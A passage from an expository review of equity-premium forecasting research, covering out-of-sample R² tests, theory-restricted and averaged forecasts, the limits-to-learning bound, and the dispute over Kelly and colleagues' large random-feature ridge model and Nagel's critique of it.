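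Many predictors owed their good records to the oil-shock recession of 1973–1975. The S&P 500 fell from 108 in October 1973 to 64 in September 1974, then recovered to 95 by the following June. Several regressions forecast these swings well, but over the next thirty years, none of the annual regressions that used only information available at the time beat the historical average. The table gives R² in percent for annual forecasts.

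| Predictor | In-sample, full record | Out-of-sample, full record | Out-of-sample, 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend–price ratio | 0.49 | −2.06 | −15.14 |
| Earnings–price ratio | 1.08 | −1.78 | −5.98 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.20 | −1.72 | −29.31 |
| Investment-to-capital ratio | 6.63 | −1.77 | −18.02 |
| Net equity expansion | 8.15 | −5.07 | −8.63 |
| Equity share of new financing | 9.15 | 2.04 | −15.33 |

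Estimation error alone cannot explain the last column. Welch and Goyal also fitted regressions to the full record, including 1976–2005, and scored them on those thirty years only. All six still had a negative R².

Correcting the slopes for bias also left the monthly out-of-sample R² negative for both the earnings–price and dividend–price ratios. Stambaugh's correction raised R² for the earnings–price ratio from −1.21% to −0.54%, and Lewellen's raised it to −0.01%. For the dividend–price ratio, the same corrections lowered it from −0.15% to −0.31% and −1.03%, respectively.

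Hjalmarsson's simulations showed that real predictability often fails to appear out of sample, so the predictors' poor out-of-sample results could reflect a weak test. Welch and Goyal give two answers. First, they regard an out-of-sample test as a check on regressions that already look significant in-sample, where the test is stronger. When they simulated a stable book-to-market relationship, the test detected predictability in 42% of all histories, but in 67% of those with a significant in-sample result. Their second and better argument is that a weak but stable relationship should give poor forecasts early, when the coefficient is estimated from little data, and better ones later, whereas the actual predictors did well early and badly late.

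That pattern fits two explanations. Traders may have eliminated real relationships by trading on them. Or researchers may have selected variables that happened to fit the decades they could see, in which case the early success was partly in-sample. Welch and Goyal concede that their own tests reuse the data in which earlier studies found the predictors.

### Using theory to restrict the regression

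Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, replied that no sensible investor would use such regressions blindly. In the early 1930s the earnings–price ratio was very high, which should have signalled high returns, but the coefficient estimated from the short sample had the wrong sign, so the regression forecast a negative premium. They set the coefficient to zero whenever its sign contradicted theory, and the forecast to zero whenever it was negative. In their main comparison, these restrictions almost always improved performance and never worsened it.

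Welch and Goyal applied the same rules to their monthly data, and the number of predictors with a positive out-of-sample R² rose from three to eight out of 18. They were not persuaded, because the rules replaced the dividend yield's forecast with zero in 54% of months. A predictor based on the relative valuation of high-risk and low-risk stocks owed its success to 66 months between 1957 and 1963 in which the rules overrode the regression. Even with the rules, none of the seven most promising predictors had a positive out-of-sample R² over the last thirty years.

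Campbell and Thompson had a more radical remedy, which was to stop estimating the coefficients. In a company that grows steadily, the expected return equals the dividend yield plus the growth rate, and growth comes from reinvested earnings:

expected return = D/P + (1 − D/E) × ROE

Here D/P is the dividend–price ratio, D/E is the share of earnings paid out and ROE is the return on equity, or profit relative to accounting value. Suppose the dividend yield is 3%, companies pay out half their earnings and the real return on equity is 6%. The forecast real return is then 3% + 0.5 × 6% = 6% a year. In one version, Campbell and Thompson subtracted a historical average real interest rate to forecast the premium.

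Ordinary regressions on different valuation ratios gave monthly out-of-sample R² values between −0.66% and 0.32%. When theory fixed the slope and intercept, the range was 0.24% to 0.97%. These theory-based forecasts are biased because no economy grows as steadily as the formula assumes, but they contain almost none of the variance that comes from estimating a slope on noisy returns. Earnings-based ratios with the theoretical coefficients beat the historical average even in 1980–2005, when Welch and Goyal's estimated regressions failed. Much of the disagreement is therefore over how much an investor could have trusted the theory beforehand.

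### What a small R² is worth

Campbell and Thompson also asked how large an R² we should expect. Suppose the premium is μ + x + noise, where μ is its long-run mean and x is a predictable deviation that averages zero. An investor who sees x faces only the noise as risk. The squared Sharpe ratio available in a given month is (μ + x)² divided by the noise variance, and its average over time is (S² + R²)/(1 − R²), where S is the Sharpe ratio of simply holding the market. Taking the square root gives

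Sharpe ratio with the forecast = √[(S² + R²) / (1 − R²)]

For US stocks since 1871, Campbell and Thompson put the Sharpe ratio S at 0.108 a month, or 0.374 a year. Their restricted forecast from smoothed earnings had an R² of 0.43%. If that R² is the true predictability, using the forecast raises the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.37 to about 0.44. The investor's average excess return rises by about 36%, partly because the investor takes more risk. For someone with a moderate risk-aversion coefficient of 3, the gain is 1.7 percentage points a year. Such a small R² is useful because the monthly S² is only 1.2%.

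Welch and Goyal accept this arithmetic but warn that trading simulations can make a forecast look better than it is. A strategy based on the term spread seemed to add 0.14 percentage points a month. But it held the maximum allowed, 150% of wealth in stocks, in 59% of months, and about half the gain came from owning more stocks while stocks did well. Another apparent gain, of 0.06 points a month, depended on consumption data that the government publishes one or two months late. With a one-month delay, it became a loss of 0.12 points a month.

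### Averaging many weak forecasts

In 2010 the economists David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou proposed running a separate regression for each predictor and averaging the forecasts. The averaged forecast beat the historical mean more consistently than the individual forecasts did.

Averaging works because each regression picks up different accidents of the sample, and these partly cancel. If N forecasts each have estimation variance v, and their errors have a correlation of c with one another, the average has estimation variance

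v × [1 + (N − 1)c] / N

This is v/N when c = 0, but averaging has no benefit when c = 1. Valuation ratios are closer to the second case than one would like because they all use the same price.

Suppose ten uncorrelated predictors each explain 0.2% of the variance of monthly returns, and the training window is 240 months. Error in estimating one coefficient lowers the expected out-of-sample R² by about 0.42 percentage points, so each single-predictor forecast has an expected R² of about −0.22%. A regression on all ten predictors could explain 2% of the variance, but estimation error lowers its expected R² by about 4.1 percentage points, to about −2.1%. Averaging the ten single-predictor forecasts gives an expected R² of about +0.34%.

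The average succeeds because it uses a tenth of each estimated coefficient, which keeps a tenth of the combined signal but only a hundredth of the combined estimation variance. Averaging therefore shrinks the coefficients strongly. It shrinks them too much here, since multiplying them by about one third instead of a tenth would give +0.65%.

Estimating the right amount of shrinkage is hard. Welch and Goyal mixed each regression forecast with the historical average, using the weight that had worked best up to that point. In the annual tests, almost every mixture still did worse than the historical average alone. *How to Dominate the Historical Average* (2024) reports more success with a method that uses each predictor conservatively, which allows many of them to forecast the premium.

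### Twenty-nine newer predictors

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data through 2021. They tested 29 variables from 26 papers published after the original study, along with the 17 older ones. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample. Half of the rest performed poorly out of sample, which leaves at most nine or ten. Goyal and colleagues say only a small number still perform reasonably well both in-sample and out of sample.

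A table that accompanies an earlier draft, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, gives results for each variable with data to 2020. Three of the newer predictors pass both tests in at least one version:

- **Accruals**, the part of companies' reported earnings that they have not yet received in cash, have an out-of-sample R² of 12% to 17%.
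- **Consumption growth at the end of the year** scores 5% to 7%.
- **Corporate cash flows** score 5% in one version and −7% in another.

These scores are for annual returns, so they are not comparable with monthly scores, and they are based on few observations. In the same table, a predictor that Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt introduced in 2013 has an in-sample t-statistic of 3.44 and an out-of-sample R² of −2.21%. Among the older predictors, the equity share of new financing was Welch and Goyal's one success in annual data, though they had reserved judgement on it, and it now scores −0.3% or −16%. The investment-to-capital ratio, which had failed in their annual tests, scores +2.26% on quarterly data.

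*Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* calls the poor results for new predictors surprising, because researchers had by then adopted both the out-of-sample test and Campbell and Thompson's restrictions. That adoption may partly explain the poor results. If researchers publish a predictor only when it passes an out-of-sample test on the shared historical record, that record has become validation data, and only the years after publication are new data.

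### The limits-to-learning gap

Chen and colleagues argue that a negative out-of-sample R², which has so far counted against a predictor, can instead reflect a failure to learn. Their estimate that the market is at least 20% predictable is based on a quantity they call the limits-to-learning gap, L, which is a lower bound on a model's estimation error.

Write the return as y = f + ε, where f is the predictable part and ε is noise with variance σ². Many methods, including ridge regression, make a forecast that is a weighted sum of the training returns, with weights that depend only on the predictors. Each training return contains some noise, and the weighted sum carries it into the forecast. If the weight on training month τ is k_τ, the noise in the forecast has variance

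σ² × (sum of the squared weights k_τ²)

L is the sum of squared weights, averaged over the test months. It measures how much of the training noise reappears in the forecasts. The historical average puts a weight of 1/T on each of T months, so its L is T × 1/T² = 1/T. A lightly penalised regression with thousands of features can have a much larger L. L doesn't depend on the returns, so replacing them with coin flips would not change it.

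In the error formula from the first section, the noise is σ² and the variance is σ²L. The squared bias cannot be negative, so dropping it gives, in large samples,

mean squared error ≥ σ²(1 + L)

Dividing both sides by the average squared return turns the left side into 1 − R²_OOS, where R²_OOS is the out-of-sample R² against a forecast of zero. On the right, σ² becomes 1 − R²_pop, where R²_pop is the population R². Rearranging gives the bound:

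R²_pop ≥ (R²_OOS + L) / (1 + L)

Suppose a model has R²_OOS = −0.10 and L = 0.375. Then

R²_pop ≥ (−0.10 + 0.375) / 1.375 = 0.275 / 1.375 = 0.20

If returns were unpredictable, this model should have scored about −0.375, because its forecasts would contain only noise from the training data. It scored −0.10, and the bound implies that a real signal made up the difference.

Chen and colleagues trained ridge regressions on data from 1933–1989 and tested them on data from 1990–2024. The inputs were up to 20,000 random nonlinear transformations of 14 standard predictors and past market returns. For market returns, the bound was about 20% a month.

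### Is the market 20% predictable?

If the claim were correct, Campbell and Thompson's formula implies that an investor who knew the true relationship would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.8, nearly five times the market's. The first section gave 1.7 because it left out the market's own average return. With a risk aversion of 3 and unlimited borrowing and short selling, this investor would earn an average excess return of 8.8% a month, compared with 0.4% without the forecast. Campbell and Thompson thought that regressions with a large R² would be "too profitable to believe" and advised investors to suspect that they are spurious.

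The estimate is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. Allowing for sampling error at the 95% level, the bound is 19% with one type of transformation and 9% with another. Even 9% would mean an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.2. Both figures are the highest that Chen and colleagues found across many model sizes. The 95% level applies to one model chosen in advance, not to the best of many, so the true confidence level is lower.

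The bound depends heavily on the assumption that the noise is independent and identically distributed. Suppose returns are unpredictable but their volatility changes. The expected score is then

R²_OOS = −L × (noise variance in training / noise variance in testing)

where the training months that the forecast weights most heavily count most. With L = 0.375, a score of −0.10 arises from pure noise if the variance in those months was about 27% of the variance in the test period, or roughly half the volatility. The formula would still report 20% predictability. The rescaling by recent volatility, which Chen and colleagues measure over the previous 36 months, is there to guard against this. They also simulated unpredictable returns with clustered volatility, and the bound, with its allowance for sampling error, held.

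Those simulations drew the noise independently of the predictors, as the theory requires, but in real market data the two are related. An unexpected jump in prices lowers the next month's dividend–price ratio, and this link also biases slopes in ordinary regressions. The model's inputs include past market returns, which contain past noise, and stock variance, which is related to the size of the noise. Removing the persistence from each series, as Chen and colleagues do, should weaken some of these effects. How much they distort the bound is unknown, but simulations with realistic links between returns and predictors could measure it.

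The bound seems to track real predictability in other series. Chen and colleagues computed it for 14 variables and compared it with the best out-of-sample R² from their more flexible models. One version of the bound had a correlation of 0.80 with those scores across the variables. For surprises in the Treasury-bill rate, the bound and the best score were both 10%. For market returns, the bound was 9% or 19%, and the best score was 2%. The market may have a more complicated pattern, but traders compete to remove any pattern they can find in stock returns, whereas nobody can directly buy the Treasury-bill rate's forecast error.

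Chen and colleagues can reply that traders cannot find this pattern. Investors have the same limited history as researchers, so a pattern could survive for decades because nobody has enough data to learn it. This also answers the objection that such profits are not credible, since only a hypothetical investor who already knew the relationship would achieve the Sharpe ratio of 1.8. Kelly and Xiu expected return predictability to be "small and fiercely competed over". Kelly is a co-author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible if traders cannot exploit most of the predictability.

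On that reading, a forecaster today cannot use the 20%. The bound does not provide a forecast or identify the pattern, and the model it is based on did worse than predicting zero every month. The best market forecast in the paper reached an out-of-sample R² of 2%, and Chen and colleagues picked it from many versions after seeing the test results.

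## A market forecast from 12 months of data and 12,000 features

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) forecast the US stock market with up to 12,000 explanatory variables, or features, while fitting each model to only 12 months of returns. A trading strategy based on the forecasts earned more than its exposure to the market could explain, even though the break-even arithmetic of ordinary regression implies that such models should fail badly. Kelly and colleagues concluded that forecasters should generally prefer larger models, even when data are scarce. In a set of slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, they advise forecasters to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, and Chen and colleagues later used the same kind of model to estimate that the market is 20%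 predictable.

### How the model works

The inputs are 14 of the standard predictors described in the previous section, plus the previous month's market return. Kelly and colleagues divide each predictor by its historical standard deviation and each market return by the market's volatility over the preceding 12 months. Their prepared sample runs from 1930 to 2020.

They turn the 15 inputs into thousands of features with a technique called random Fourier features, which the computer scientists Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. Let G₁ to G₁₅ be the inputs in a given month. The computer draws 15 random weights from a normal distribution and forms the weighted sum

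s = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w₁₅G₁₅

It then calculates two features, sin(2s) and cos(2s). Repeating this with 6,000 sets of weights gives 12,000 features. The factor of 2 is a setting, called the bandwidth, that controls how quickly the sine and cosine rise and fall as the inputs change.

The features add no information to the original 15 numbers, but they make the model more flexible, because a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate any smooth function of the inputs. The result is a two-layer neural network with fixed random weights in the first layer and weights fitted to returns in the second.

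That second layer is a ridge regression. It chooses the 12,000 coefficients that minimise

average squared error in the training window + z × (sum of squared coefficients)

Kelly and colleagues tried values of the penalty z from 0.001 to 1,000. As z approaches zero, the method becomes ridgeless regression. Their regression has no intercept, so a very large penalty pulls the forecast toward zero instead of toward the average return.

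Each month, they fit the model to the latest 12 months of data and forecast the next month. They then took a position in the market proportional to the forecast, betting on a fall when the forecast was negative. They repeated this with 1,000 independent draws of the random weights and averaged the performance figures.

### What Kelly and colleagues found

The table compares the paper's largest model with linear regressions on the original 15 inputs, all with a 12-month window. R² is monthly and measured against a forecast of zero. The information ratio is alpha, the average return that market exposure does not explain, divided by the standard deviation of the unexplained return. The last column gives the worst monthly loss in standard deviations.

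| Model | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 inputs, ridgeless | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 | 98.5 |
| 15 inputs, z = 1,000 | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| 12,000 features, z = 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1.2 |

The large model's alpha has a t-statistic of 2.9. With windows of 60 and 120 months, its information ratio is about 0.25 and the t-statistics are still above 2. Its alpha relative to the penalised linear model is also significant, with a t-statistic of 2.5. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the large model found useful nonlinear patterns.

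The strategy rarely bet on a fall, and it reduced its position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. Its most useful inputs were the previous month's market return and two measures of recent bond returns. These inputs vary more within a year than the others, which helps explain how a model might learn something from a 12-month window. The strategy's information ratio was about half as large in 1975–2020 as in 1930–1974.

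The Sharpe ratio of 0.47 is not remarkable by itself. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.51 for holding the market from 1931 to 2020. The case for the model therefore depends on its alpha. The best mixture of the market and a strategy with an information ratio of 0.31 would have had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.60.

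The R² of 0.6% is also modest. The market return averaged well above zero, so a forecaster who knew that average in advance and predicted it every month would have had an R² of about 2%, measured against a forecast of zero.

Kelly and colleagues argue that R² is a poor measure of a forecast's value to an investor. Suppose a perfectly informed forecast would explain 1% of the variance of returns, and a model's forecasts are always exactly three times too large. The model's out-of-sample R² is −3%, but a strategy with positions proportional to its forecasts has the same Sharpe ratio as one based on the perfect forecast, because tripling every position triples both the average return and the risk. This argument requires the forecasts to be too large by the same factor every time. If some training windows produce far more extreme forecasts than others, the strategy takes its largest positions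 when estimation error is largest, as probably happened with the ridgeless regression on 15 inputs.

Researchers disagree about the source of the alpha. The economist Stefan Nagel argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the model mostly averages recent returns. Kelly and Malamud (2025) respond to the critics in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*. The next section covers that dispute. A more basic question is why a model with a thousand coefficients per observation can forecast tolerably at all.

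### Many perfect fits, and the smallest one

When a regression has more coefficients than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. Ridgeless regression uses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

An extreme case shows why this helps. Suppose the training window is a single month with a return of 3%, and each feature is randomly +1 or −1. With one feature, the coefficient must be +3 or −3, so next month's forecast is also +3% or −3%. With 100 features, the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients gives each one a size of 0.03. In the training month, all 100 contributions have the same sign and add up to 3%. In the next month, the features have new random signs, so the contributions mostly cancel and the forecast is typically about 0.3% in size. With 10,000 features, it is about 0.03%. Adding features moves the forecasts closer to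 zero, even though the model still fits the training month perfectly.

A formula extends this to longer windows. Let σ² be the variance of the noise and γ the number of parameters divided by the number of observations. If the features are unrelated to one another, have equal variance and contain no signal, ridgeless regression adds the following to the squared error of a zero forecast:

added error = σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1

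Guo and colleagues take this from a 2022 paper by the statistician Trevor Hastie and co-authors. When γ is below 1, ridgeless regression is ordinary least squares, and the added error is σ²γ/(1 − γ), as in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (Coqueret and Laguerre, 2025). Both expressions are large-sample approximations.

| γ | Added error | Expected R² against zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 σ² | −100% |
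| 0.9 | 9.0 σ² | −900% |
| 1.1 | 10.0 σ² | −1,000% |
| 2 | 1.0 σ² | −100% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 σ² | −0.1% |

The error becomes infinite at γ = 1, where the model has just enough coefficients to fit every return. There is usually only one such fit, and it may require very large coefficients. Adding more features allows other perfect fits with smaller coefficients. The linear model with 15 inputs and 12 months of data has a γ of 1.25, which is close to 1, and the formula gives it an R² of −400%. Its actual score was much worse, probably because its inputs are highly correlated and several barely change within a year.

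When features contain real signal, the error first falls as the model captures some of it, then climbs to the spike at γ = 1 and falls again. Statisticians call this full pattern double descent. In a related case, called benign overfitting, a model fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, and still forecasts well.

The data in the table above contain no signal, so the second descent involves no learning. The forecasts improve only because they shrink towards zero, or towards the average return if the regression has an intercept. Guo and colleagues found the same spike and second descent in US market data with training windows of 12, 60 and 120 months. They also fitted ridge regressions with a penalty of one billion. The resulting forecasts were practically equal to the historical average, and had lower errors than those of the ridgeless models at every value of γ.

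### How much signal a perfect fit can use

Real signal changes the calculation surprisingly little. Let S be the variance of the predictable part of returns, which is the error that a zero forecast makes by ignoring it. With unrelated features and a stable relationship, the ridgeless forecast's error beyond the noise is

S(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

The model captures a share 1/γ of the signal and pays σ²/(γ − 1) in estimation error. It beats a zero forecast only if

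S/σ² > γ/(γ − 1)

The right-hand side is always greater than 1, so the signal would have to be stronger than the noise, which means a population R² above 50%. That is well above even Chen and colleagues' 20%. With a population R² of 1% and γ = 1,000, the model captures a thousandth of the signal and has an expected R² of about −0.1%, almost the same as it would have with no signal.

These formulas do not describe the 12,000-feature model exactly, because its features are all built from the same 15 inputs and are strongly correlated. Correlation can help if most of the signal lies in the few patterns that many features share, because a model can then learn those patterns and spread the noise thinly over the rest. Kelly and colleagues note that benign overfitting arises in this situation. Benign overfitting also requires fairly clean data, and image labels are more likely to be clean than monthly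 returns.

### Counting effective parameters

The number of coefficients is a poor measure of complexity because a larger model can make smaller forecasts. Effective degrees of freedom measure how closely the fitted values follow the training returns. Raising one month's return by one percentage point and refitting the model changes that month's fitted value. The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these changes, in percentage points, when each month's return is raised in turn.

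For a 12-month average, each response is 1/12 and the total is 1. For a model that fits 12 months perfectly, each response is 1 and the total is 12, however many features it has. For a ridge regression with an intercept, the formula is

effective degrees of freedom = 1 + sum of dⱼ/(dⱼ + z)

where dⱼ is the variance of the features along the j-th of their independent directions. The 1 is for the intercept.

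With 12 months of data there are at most 11 such directions after allowance for the mean. If each of the 12,000 features has a variance of 1, and the total is spread evenly, each direction has a variance of about 1,091. A penalty of 1,000 then gives

1 + 11 × 1,091/2,091 ≈ 6.7

This is an upper limit, since an uneven spread gives a lower figure. An ordinary regression on 15 predictors with 60 months of data has 16 effective degrees of freedom. By this measure, the penalised model with 12,000 features is less than half as complex. With a penalty of one billion, its effective degrees of freedom would be very close to 1.

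When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty each month from the training data, the median was 2.49 with a 12-month window. The fitted model was therefore usually closer to a line with one slope than to a model as complex as 12,000 features would imply. Kelly and Malamud likewise distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity.

### The theorem behind the advice

Kelly and colleagues also offer a proof that larger models are better. They assume that the true return depends on a very large number of features and that the forecaster sees only a fraction of them. They show that as this fraction rises, the expected out-of-sample R² and the Sharpe ratio of the timing strategy rise, provided the forecaster always uses the best ridge penalty.

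The proof lets the numbers of features and observations grow without limit at a fixed ratio. It assumes that noise is independent over time with constant variance, and that the relationship between the features and the outcome never changes. The true coefficients are random, with an average of zero and the same expected size for every feature, so the signal is spread evenly across the features. The visible features must have the same overall correlation structure however many of them the forecaster sees, and little correlation in aggregate with the hidden ones.

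Under these conditions, every added feature brings its share of real signal, and the best penalty limits the extra estimation error. This implies little about features without signal, and Kelly and colleagues warn that their result does not justify adding arbitrary predictors. In their market model, the extra features are only transformations of the same 15 inputs. They also acknowledge that a random-feature regression this complex can learn only part of the true function, and that which part it learns depends on how the features were generated.

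Their illustration shows how modest the benefit can be. Someone who knew the true relationship could explain one sixth of the variance of returns and earn a Sharpe ratio of 0.35 per period. But there are ten true features for every observation, and according to their formulas, a forecaster who sees all of the features and uses the best penalty gets an R² of about 0.27% and a Sharpe ratio of about 0.05. Larger models do better throughout the illustration, but even the largest captures only a small part of what is predictable.

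### What the penalty has to do

*Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?* (Shen and Xiu, 2025) studies signals so weak that, in large samples, a forecast of zero is nearly as good as the best possible forecast. It then examines the small remaining differences between methods.

In this setting, ridgeless regression and every other linear model that fits the training data perfectly always do worse than a forecast of zero. Ridge regression does better than zero if the penalty is large enough, and the paper's formula implies that any penalty above half the best one is. A forecaster who is unsure how strong the signal is should therefore err towards a heavy penalty, which wastes some of the signal but does not make the forecast worse than zero.

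The gain is tiny when the features are unrelated. With equal variances, the best ridge regression reduces the squared error by about

S²/(γσ²)

For a population R² of 1%, that is about 0.01% of the variance of returns when γ = 1 and 0.00001% when γ = 1,000. If the 12,000-feature model did pick up real signal of several tenths of a percent, it must have been through correlations among its features, which this theory assumes are limited.

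Lasso, a popular alternative, penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets many of them to exactly zero. Shen and Xiu proved that it cannot beat a zero forecast at any penalty when signals are this weak, even if only a few predictors matter. It cannot separate the weak predictors from the irrelevant ones, and it matches the zero forecast only when the penalty is so large that it discards practically every predictor. In their simulations, random forests, which average many decision trees, beat the zero forecast. Boosted trees, which add together successive small trees and tend to rely on fewer variables, did worse than the zero forecast. The proofs assume normally distributed features, but the simulations agreed with them in samples of a few hundred observations, which is still far more than 12 months of data provide.

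Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, derived similar limits for random features themselves. The ridge forecast can't beat a forecast of zero if the penalty is below a certain level, however strong the signal. At heavier penalties, it beats zero only if the signal-to-noise ratio is above a minimum, which falls as the penalty rises. Laguerre calls the curve of these minimums the SNR frontier.

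No penalty works when the true relationship gives equal weight to every pattern in a complete set of basic patterns, including those that the random features barely represent. Kelly and colleagues instead assume that the signal is spread evenly over the features, which places more of it in the patterns that the features share. Whether a large model can learn anything therefore depends on how well its features match the true relationship, and the forecaster cannot check this in advance.

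### When the relationship changes

All the results so far assume that the future resembles the training window. Coqueret and Laguerre allow the true coefficients to change between training and testing, which they call posterior drift. If D is the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients and the features are unrelated, drift adds D to the ridgeless model's squared error when γ is below 1 and D/γ when γ is above 1. Drift adds little error to a very large model of this kind because the model learned little of the original relationship.

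With random features, however, Laguerre finds that drift always raises the signal-to-noise ratio needed to beat zero. If the signal is weaker in the test period than in training, the damage relative to a stable market grows with the number of features. This is plausibly because correlated random features learn more of the old relationship as their number rises, so the forecast suffers more when that relationship weakens. Laguerre proposes estimating the signal-to-noise ratio of market returns, assuming it will fall, and setting the penalty high enough for the forecast to beat zero even then.

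A forecaster can also change the length of the training window. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* divides forecast error into the usual noise, bias and variance, plus the error from using data from a market that has since changed. A longer window reduces the variance but increases this last error, so the best length depends on the size of the model.

Suppose that estimating p coefficients from T months of data adds forecast error equal to p/T of the variance of returns, and that each month in the window adds another 0.01% because older data are less relevant. With one predictor, the total added error is smallest with a 100-month window, at 2% of the variance. With 15 predictors, it is smallest with a 387-month window, at 7.7%. The 14 extra predictors are therefore worth including only if they explain at least another 5.7% of the variance. In a stable market, the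 forecaster could reduce the estimation error as far as necessary by using a longer history.

The paper proposes an algorithm that chooses the model and the window together. It compares candidates in pairs on recent data, picks a suitable look-back period for each comparison and eliminates the losers. The test used daily returns on 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016, with accuracy measured monthly. The algorithm's R², measured against a forecast of zero, was 4.9%, about 0.6 percentage points (14%) higher than that of the best fixed-window method. The monthly Sharpe ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.33. Over 323 months, each ratio has a standard error of almost 0.06, although the difference between two similar strategies is estimated more precisely.

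The gains were largest in recessions, when old data should be least useful. In the 1990 recession the algorithm's R² was 2.7%, compared with 0.9% for the shortest fixed window and negative values for the medium and long windows. In 2001 it was 12.5%, against 11.7% for the best long window, and in 2008 it was 4.1% against 3.9%. So the clear advantage over fixed windows comes mainly from the 1990 recession, which lasted eight months. The 17 portfolios provide less evidence than they seem to, because industries tend to rise and fall together.

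## What the 12,000-feature model had learned

The market-timing strategy of Kelly and colleagues had an alpha with a t-statistic of 2.9, although each forecast came from a model trained on only 12 months of returns. At least six papers had challenged the study by August 2025, according to Brown's *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (2025). The economist Stefan Nagel reproduced the performance figures in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, so the dispute is over what produced them. The model may have found relationships between its 15 predictors and later returns, or it may have applied a rule that would have been the same whatever the returns were and that happened to make money.

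### A weighted sum of twelve returns

Each forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 returns in the training window, where r₁ is the most recent:

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

As in any ridge regression with a fixed penalty, the weights depend only on the predictors. Chen and colleagues relied on this property for their bound on predictability. Nagel worked out what the weights look like when the features are thousands of random waves.

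Each random draw turns a month's 15 inputs into a single number, s, and the model uses the sine and cosine of 2s as features. Let s′ be the number for some other month. Multiplying each feature's values in the two months and adding the products gives

sin(2s) sin(2s′) + cos(2s) cos(2s′) = cos(2(s − s′))

Across draws, s − s′ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance d², the sum of the squared differences between the two months' inputs. The cosine therefore has an average of

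similarity = exp(−2d²)

This equals 1 if the predictors are the same in both months, and it approaches 0 as they differ more. With 6,000 draws, the model's average is usually within 0.01 of the formula. Ridge regression uses the features only through these products, so the 12,000 random features amount to one fixed measure of how alike two months are.

Ridgeless regression finds the weights by solving 12 equations, one for each training month i:

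w₁ × similarity(i, 1) + … + w₁₂ × similarity(i, 12) = similarity(i, today)

A past return gets a large weight if the predictors just before it were close to today's. The equations also lower the weights of months that resemble each other, because they contain much the same information.

### An example with three months

Suppose the window contains only three returns. Most of the predictors drift slowly, so let predictor values one month apart have a similarity of 0.5, values two months apart 0.4, and values three months apart 0.3. The equations are

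w₁ + 0.5w₂ + 0.4w₃ = 0.5

0.5w₁ + w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 0.4

0.4w₁ + 0.5w₂ + w₃ = 0.3

If the predictors' variance doubles, every d² doubles and every similarity is squared, to 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09. The table gives the solution in both cases, and the forecast when the last three returns were 4%, −1% and 2%, most recent first.

| | Calm predictors | Volatile predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the latest return | 0.39 | 0.22 |
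| Weight on the return before that | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Weight on the oldest return | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Forecast | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The forecast follows recent returns, an approach investors call momentum, and shrinks when the predictors are volatile. Nagel calls the combination volatility-timed momentum. The three returns had no influence on the weights, which would be the same in a market where gains were usually followed by losses.

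That alone does not prove that the model cannot learn. An ordinary regression on the dividend yield also forecasts with a weighted sum of past returns, with weights that depend only on the predictor. It learns because, when today's yield is high, it gives more weight to returns that followed high yields than to returns that followed low ones. A similarity-based forecast trained on a century of data would work in much the same way, by finding earlier decades when the predictors were similar to today's. In a 12-month window, however, the closest match to this month's dividend yield is usually last month's, so the weights mostly reflect how recent each return is.

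Kelly and colleagues also divide each feature by its standard deviation within the window. Nagel has no exact formula for this version, so this step in the argument rests on measurement. He found that adding 0.69 times the average of today's 12 similarities to each of them reproduces that version closely. The resulting weights on the latest return had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's own, and the resulting forecasts had a correlation of 0.93.

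### A simple rule that behaves the same way

Nagel then built a simple rule with the same two properties. It averages the last 12 returns, with weights that fall steadily from 12/78 for the latest to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the result by the average variance of the 15 predictors over those 12 months.

Nagel tested it on unscaled returns, because dividing returns by their recent volatility, as Kelly and colleagues do, can create a little predictability. The ridgeless 12,000-feature strategy had an information ratio of 0.26, and its alpha had a t-statistic of 2.4. The simple rule did better, with 0.39 and 3.7. After Nagel controlled for the simple rule as well as the market, the t-statistic of the large model's alpha fell to 0.9. He found the same mechanism with training windows of 60 and 120 months.

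Kelly and colleagues interpreted the strategy's smaller positions before recessions as something the model had learned. The simple rule also cuts its positions before recessions, because the predictors become volatile.

*Virtue of Complexity*, a set of seminar slides by 양 (2025), summarises how Kelly and Malamud answered this and other criticisms. They call Nagel's rule a distillation, meaning a simple model that someone builds to imitate a complex one after seeing its output. Nobody had proposed the rule as a benchmark beforehand, and an investor in 1930 would have had no particular reason to choose it. This is a fair point about what an investor could have done without the large model, but it has less bearing on what the model learned, since Nagel derived the rule from the model's own equations.

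### Changing the returns, then the predictors

If the model had learned from past returns that market movements tend to continue, it should stop betting on continuation in data where they tend to reverse. To test this, Nagel added an artificial series to the actual returns. In this series, 20% of each month's shock reversed in each of the next two months. The shocks had a standard deviation of 10%, nearly twice the market's monthly volatility, so reversals dominated the combined series.

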